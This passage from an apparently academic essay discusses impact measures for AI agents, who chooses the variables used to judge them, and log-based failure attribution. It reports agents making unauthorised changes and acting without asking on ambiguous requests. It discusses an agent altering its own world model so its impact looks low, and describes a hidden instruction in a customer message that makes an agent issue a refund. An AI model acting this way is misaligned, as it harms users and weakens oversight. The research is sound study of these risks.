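Other researchers now test agents for particular kinds of damage without trying to define impact in general. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) concerns coding agents that complete a harmless request but also do damage, such as by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. For each task, its designers specified in advance which changes the user had authorised, and they counted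 any other change except routine bookkeeping as collateral damage. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of it came from ambiguous requests, where the designers authorised no change until the agent had asked what the user meant. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included collateral damage.

This method handles pre-emption better than the general formulas. It checks a record of what the agent did, so an unauthorised email counts against the agent even if a colleague would have sent the same one a minute later. But it covers only the changes that the tools record. It also depends on the list of authorised changes, which *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes as an "auditable default rather than a universally correct boundary". In one of its tasks, a user asks an agent to move a meeting that includes people from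 outside the company. If the agent sends them new invitations, the benchmark counts this as damage, though in many offices people would expect an assistant to send them.

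## Who would choose the representation used to judge an AI agent

The impact formulas give different scores for the same action depending on how someone describes the agent's surroundings. That description could come from the agent's designer, a human overseer, the agent itself, the people it affects, or a court or regulator after something goes wrong.

### The designer

The designer usually chooses the representation. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write that the designer of any impact penalty must choose a baseline, a way to measure departures from it, and the size of the penalty.

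In one example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI system runs a chemical plant and can choose between several reactions. Its designer rewards production and penalises the mass of waste released. Some waste, such as oxygen, is harmless, and some is toxic. The system may therefore prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because a large penalty shuts the plant down and a small one still allows the toxic waste. The designer has to distinguish toxic waste from harmless waste, which requires knowing that the difference matters. They conclude that impact measures still need some notion of the value of different effects.

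Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, similarly conclude that a meaningful definition of impact depends on which changes people care about. They use an argument from Stuart Armstrong. Suppose a designer tries to avoid questions of value by tracking only large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets. An AI might calculate that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly to one side, and that this will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison, because it would displace far less mass.

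A designer may need only a rough list. Naiff and Goel point out that we would consider the moon's disappearance a high impact even if we cared only about its knock-on effects, so a designer can include the moon as a proxy for other things. A designer can also err towards overestimating impact, since this makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. Lindner and colleagues add that designers can test and revise their choices, much as a firm might run a trading system on past market data before letting it trade. But a test reveals a side effect only if someone is looking for it.

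The designer may also have to supply a causal model. An agent should not undo its own task, as one did when it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. But if an agent opens the front door to go shopping, it should undo that change by closing the door, because the wind could blow in and knock over a vase. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to distinguish these cases. The agent could undo changes it made on the way to its goal, but not changes to variables that depend on the goal itself. Someone must draw the graph first, so using causation here doesn't remove the need to choose variables.

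Results can even depend on which part of a system the designer treats as the agent. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, considers a program that estimates how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. The action changes the program's surroundings, which affect its reward. If we treat the whole program as an agent seeking reward, it has an incentive to control its surroundings as a means to reward. If we treat only the part that maximises the estimate as the agent, the change in the surroundings is only a side effect, because the estimate depends only on the present situation and the action. The program is physically identical in both models, and Carey warns that even on the second description its influence on its surroundings could be finely tuned to its objective.

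### A human overseer

A designer who can't anticipate everything could have the agent ask its user what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that asks this about features of its environment. A feature is a variable, such as whether a carpet is clean or where a box is. The agent knows that it may change some features and must not change others, and it treats the rest as off limits until the user says otherwise.

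In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes all involve opening a door, and some also involve moving one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile. The robot prepares its question in two stages:

- **Finding the relevant features.** The robot plans the best route as if it could change any unknown feature, and notes which ones the route changes. It then plans again with different combinations of those features off limits, and adds any new features that the new routes change. It stops when it has tried every combination. In the example, this leaves the carpet, the door and the two boxes. The robot need not ask about another box and another door, because no best route changes them.
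- **Choosing the question.** The robot may ask one question about k features. If c is the set of features that the user would really let it change, let u(q, c) be the value of the best safe route it can find after asking question q. The maximum regret of q is the largest possible value of u(q′, c) − u(q, c), for any other question q′ and any set c. In other words, it is the most that the robot could lose by asking q instead of something else. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

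Zhang and colleagues tested this on a grid of 36 squares with ten carpets placed at random, over 1,500 trials. The algorithm always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, as an exhaustive search did, but with less computation. Its advantage over a simpler method that builds a question step by step was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four.

That robot already has a safe route and asks only to find a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that starts without one. It asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists. Suppose two routes both cross a rug. One also requires moving a box, and the other requires opening a door. The user has a 50% chance of allowing the robot to dirty the rug, and a 60% chance of allowing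 each of the other changes. The robot should ask about the rug first, because a refusal rules out both routes. This takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for a robot that starts with the box or the door, which the user is more likely to allow. In tests with 10 to 14 carpets, the better of two new methods asked almost as few questions as an optimal strategy, with far less computation.

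With this approach, the user answers a few concrete questions instead of describing their values in general, and can use knowledge that the robot lacks, such as what is in the boxes. But the list of features is fixed before the robot asks anything. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot already has the features and that the human understands them. If the list includes the door but not the cat, the robot can't ask whether it may let the cat out. The user might think of the cat when the robot asks about the door, which is an advantage over a fixed formula, but the method doesn't ensure this.

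Agents also don't always ask when they should. In the office tasks of *Task Success Is Not Enough*, every language model had instructions to ask if a request was ambiguous, but the models still made a change without asking in 38.8% of the runs with ambiguous requests. In a separate test of three models, a policy of seeking confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

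Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a high impact score as a reason to consult its designer rather than as a penalty. This would help when the score is high, but if the plant's system measured impact only by mass, a small quantity of toxic waste would score low and the system would not consult anyone.

### The agent's own model

A capable agent may know about effects that neither its designer nor its overseer has imagined, so there is a case for using the agent's own variables. Its designers may also have little choice about which variables it uses. Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced system might benefit from changing its features to predict the consequences of its actions better, and its designers would then not control how detailed those features were.

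The hazard is that the agent receives no penalty for effects outside its variables. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), an agent pushes a box over a rug and dirties it, because it is unaware of this effect and the penalty for it. If the agent's model has no variable for the rug, the dirt adds nothing to its impact score, however large the designer makes the penalty, so the agent never weighs the damage against delivering the box.

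An agent could leave the rug out of its model simply because nobody gave it a reason to include it. Naiff and Goel describe a more worrying possibility, in which the agent changes its model to make its impact seem low. It has an incentive to do this because it calculates its impact in that model. A false model would make the agent worse at its task only if the errors were in variables that matter to the task. A robot can deliver boxes perfectly well without knowing the state of the rug, and an impact measure is mostly there to protect things that, like the rug, don't matter to the task.

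An agent's judgments of impact could also change as it learns more, even if it doesn't want to deceive itself. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who loses their religious faith and no longer considers private blasphemy serious. They suggest letting the agent learn about the world first, then training a separate model on people's ratings of impact, so that learning the ratings needn't change the agent's picture of the world. They warn that the agent might learn to exploit errors in the model trained on those ratings.

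Overseers could try to check which variables an agent uses. Carey discusses an argument by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent that can achieve its goals under a wide enough range of changes must have learned the causal structure of its environment. But real systems are not fully general, and even when an agent has learned this structure, the knowledge may be spread over thousands or millions of numerical weights that people can't easily read or modify. An overseer might not learn that the agent's model left out the rug until the agent had dirtied it.

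### The people affected

The person who gives an agent permission may not be the one who has to live with the result. A tenant, for example, might let a robot ruin the landlord's carpet. Naiff and Goel propose combining several people's judgments. If d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub> are the impacts that two people assign to an action, the agent would use

d<sub>A,B</sub> = max(d<sub>A</sub>, d<sub>B</sub>)

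so an action has a high impact if either of them thinks it does. Naiff and Goel expect people to agree about impact more than they agree about value. Gandhi and Hitler, they say, would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, though not about whether it was good.

This rule protects people whose concerns the designer and the user don't share. But adding another person never lowers the maximum and can raise it, so with enough people the agent might be unable to do anything. The rule also assumes that everyone uses the same scale, and anyone who gave every action the highest score could block them all. People also can't object to effects they don't know about. Someone who lives near the chemical plant might never have heard of the waste product that is harming her.

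Even the choice of point of view can change the results. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the rate of unauthorised changes halves, to 7.6% of runs, if only changes visible outside the workspace count. A customer who receives a stray email and a manager who finds an unexpected comment on an internal ticket have reason to prefer different figures, although both come from the same records.

### A court or regulator after the event

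An investigator who knows what went wrong can add a variable for the rug or the toxic waste. The other side can challenge that choice, as in Halpern and Hitchcock's example of the lawyer who must justify a model. This is a considerable advantage over choosing variables in advance. But the investigator's choice comes too late to prevent the harm, and hindsight may make a danger look more obvious than it was.

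The investigator also depends on records. Researchers have recently developed several methods that use the record of an AI agent's actions to find the cause of a failure. These methods are mainly meant to show developers what to fix, but a court that used them would also adopt the choice of variables built into them.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as a causal model. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. To test a step, the method has the agent redo it and continue from there many times, and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs. Redoing an early, harmless step also means redoing every later decision, so the early step can seem important when it isn't. Shah therefore selects the last step that still makes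 a clear difference when redone. In the example this is the decision to refund, not the action that carried it out.

When two steps cause a failure only together, Shah measures the difference each makes under different combinations of the other steps and averages the results. In an artificial model with a known answer, this gave the two responsible steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step about 0. The software takes its variables from the agent's actions and tool results, and the user supplies the formula that scores the outcome. If the log recorded the decision and the refund as one step, the method could not score them separately.

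Pre-emption is still a problem. Suppose that if the agent had not issued the refund when it did, it would always have issued it one step later. Repeating the earlier decision would never change the outcome, and repeating the later step would not either, because the money has already gone by then. The method would then find no cause, for the same reason that the but-for test fails for Suzy and Billy.

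*CausalFlow* (2026) cites Halpern and Pearl as an inspiration, but its test is also closer to the but-for test, since it reruns all the later steps rather than freezing any of them. A language model proposes several corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. The log fixes the steps, but the language model chooses the alternatives, so a step can be judged not responsible because the model didn't propose the right correction. The verdict on Bob and the bomb similarly depended on whether entering the right code counted as an alternative.

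*DCFA* (2026) organises the dependencies between several agents in a graph and uses a language model to estimate how correcting an interaction might change the outcome. It does not claim to perform formal causal inference. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes other attempts to recover causal relations from logs. These methods can save an investigator a lot of work, but they can't recover a variable if the log contains no evidence about it.

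Researchers often test such methods against human judgments, which raises the question of whose judgments to use. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers read records of failures and named the agent primarily responsible and the decisive step. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then worked towards a single answer all three accepted. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead keeps the disagreements, on the grounds that annotators may reasonably make different assumptions about how the agents should have done the task.

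The disagreements show that a court could not treat the benchmark's single answer as a plain reading of the log, but they are not strong evidence that causation itself is relative. An agent must be more than a cause to be "primarily responsible," and two people could agree about every causal relation in a record but disagree about which agent should have noticed the mistake.

An investigator could instead rely on a list of authorised changes, like the one in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Three outside annotators judged a sample of the changes that agents made in that benchmark. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but reached no clear majority on others. They also agreed that the agent needed to ask a question in only 10 of 13 tasks that the designers had classed as ambiguous. An explicit list is easier to dispute, which is an advantage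 if a regulator is going to rely on it.

### Whether the chooser can be wrong

Suppose an investigator models the earlier case in which a robot breaks a vase just before a child would have. The model has variables for the robot's movement, the child's movement and the breakage, but none for whether the robot or the child hit the vase. Like the three-variable model of Suzy and Billy, it treats the robot and the child alike.

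For a realist, the investigator is wrong if she concludes that the child's movement was as much a cause as the robot's, whether she is a designer or a judge, and even if everyone affected accepts her model. But a realist about causation needn't believe that there is one correct measure of impact. The designer who penalised the mass of waste was mistaken about what was worth preventing, not about what caused the pollution.

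A pragmatist would say that the investigator is wrong if her equations make false predictions or her variables don't suit the question. Her model might be good enough for protecting vases but not for deciding who should pay for this one. The pragmatist has more difficulty when the agent chooses the model. A model without the rug suits the purposes of an agent whose only goal is to deliver boxes. To call that model bad, the pragmatist has to say that the purposes that count are those of the overseer or the rug's owner.

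On McDonald's view, no choice of background possibilities is uniquely correct, but an investigator can still be wrong about what caused what relative to the possibilities she chose. She can also choose possibilities that don't fit the question. If a court wants to know whether an agent caused a loss given that it could have asked its user first, an investigator who considers only what the agent could have done without asking may report a true causal fact that doesn't answer the court's question.
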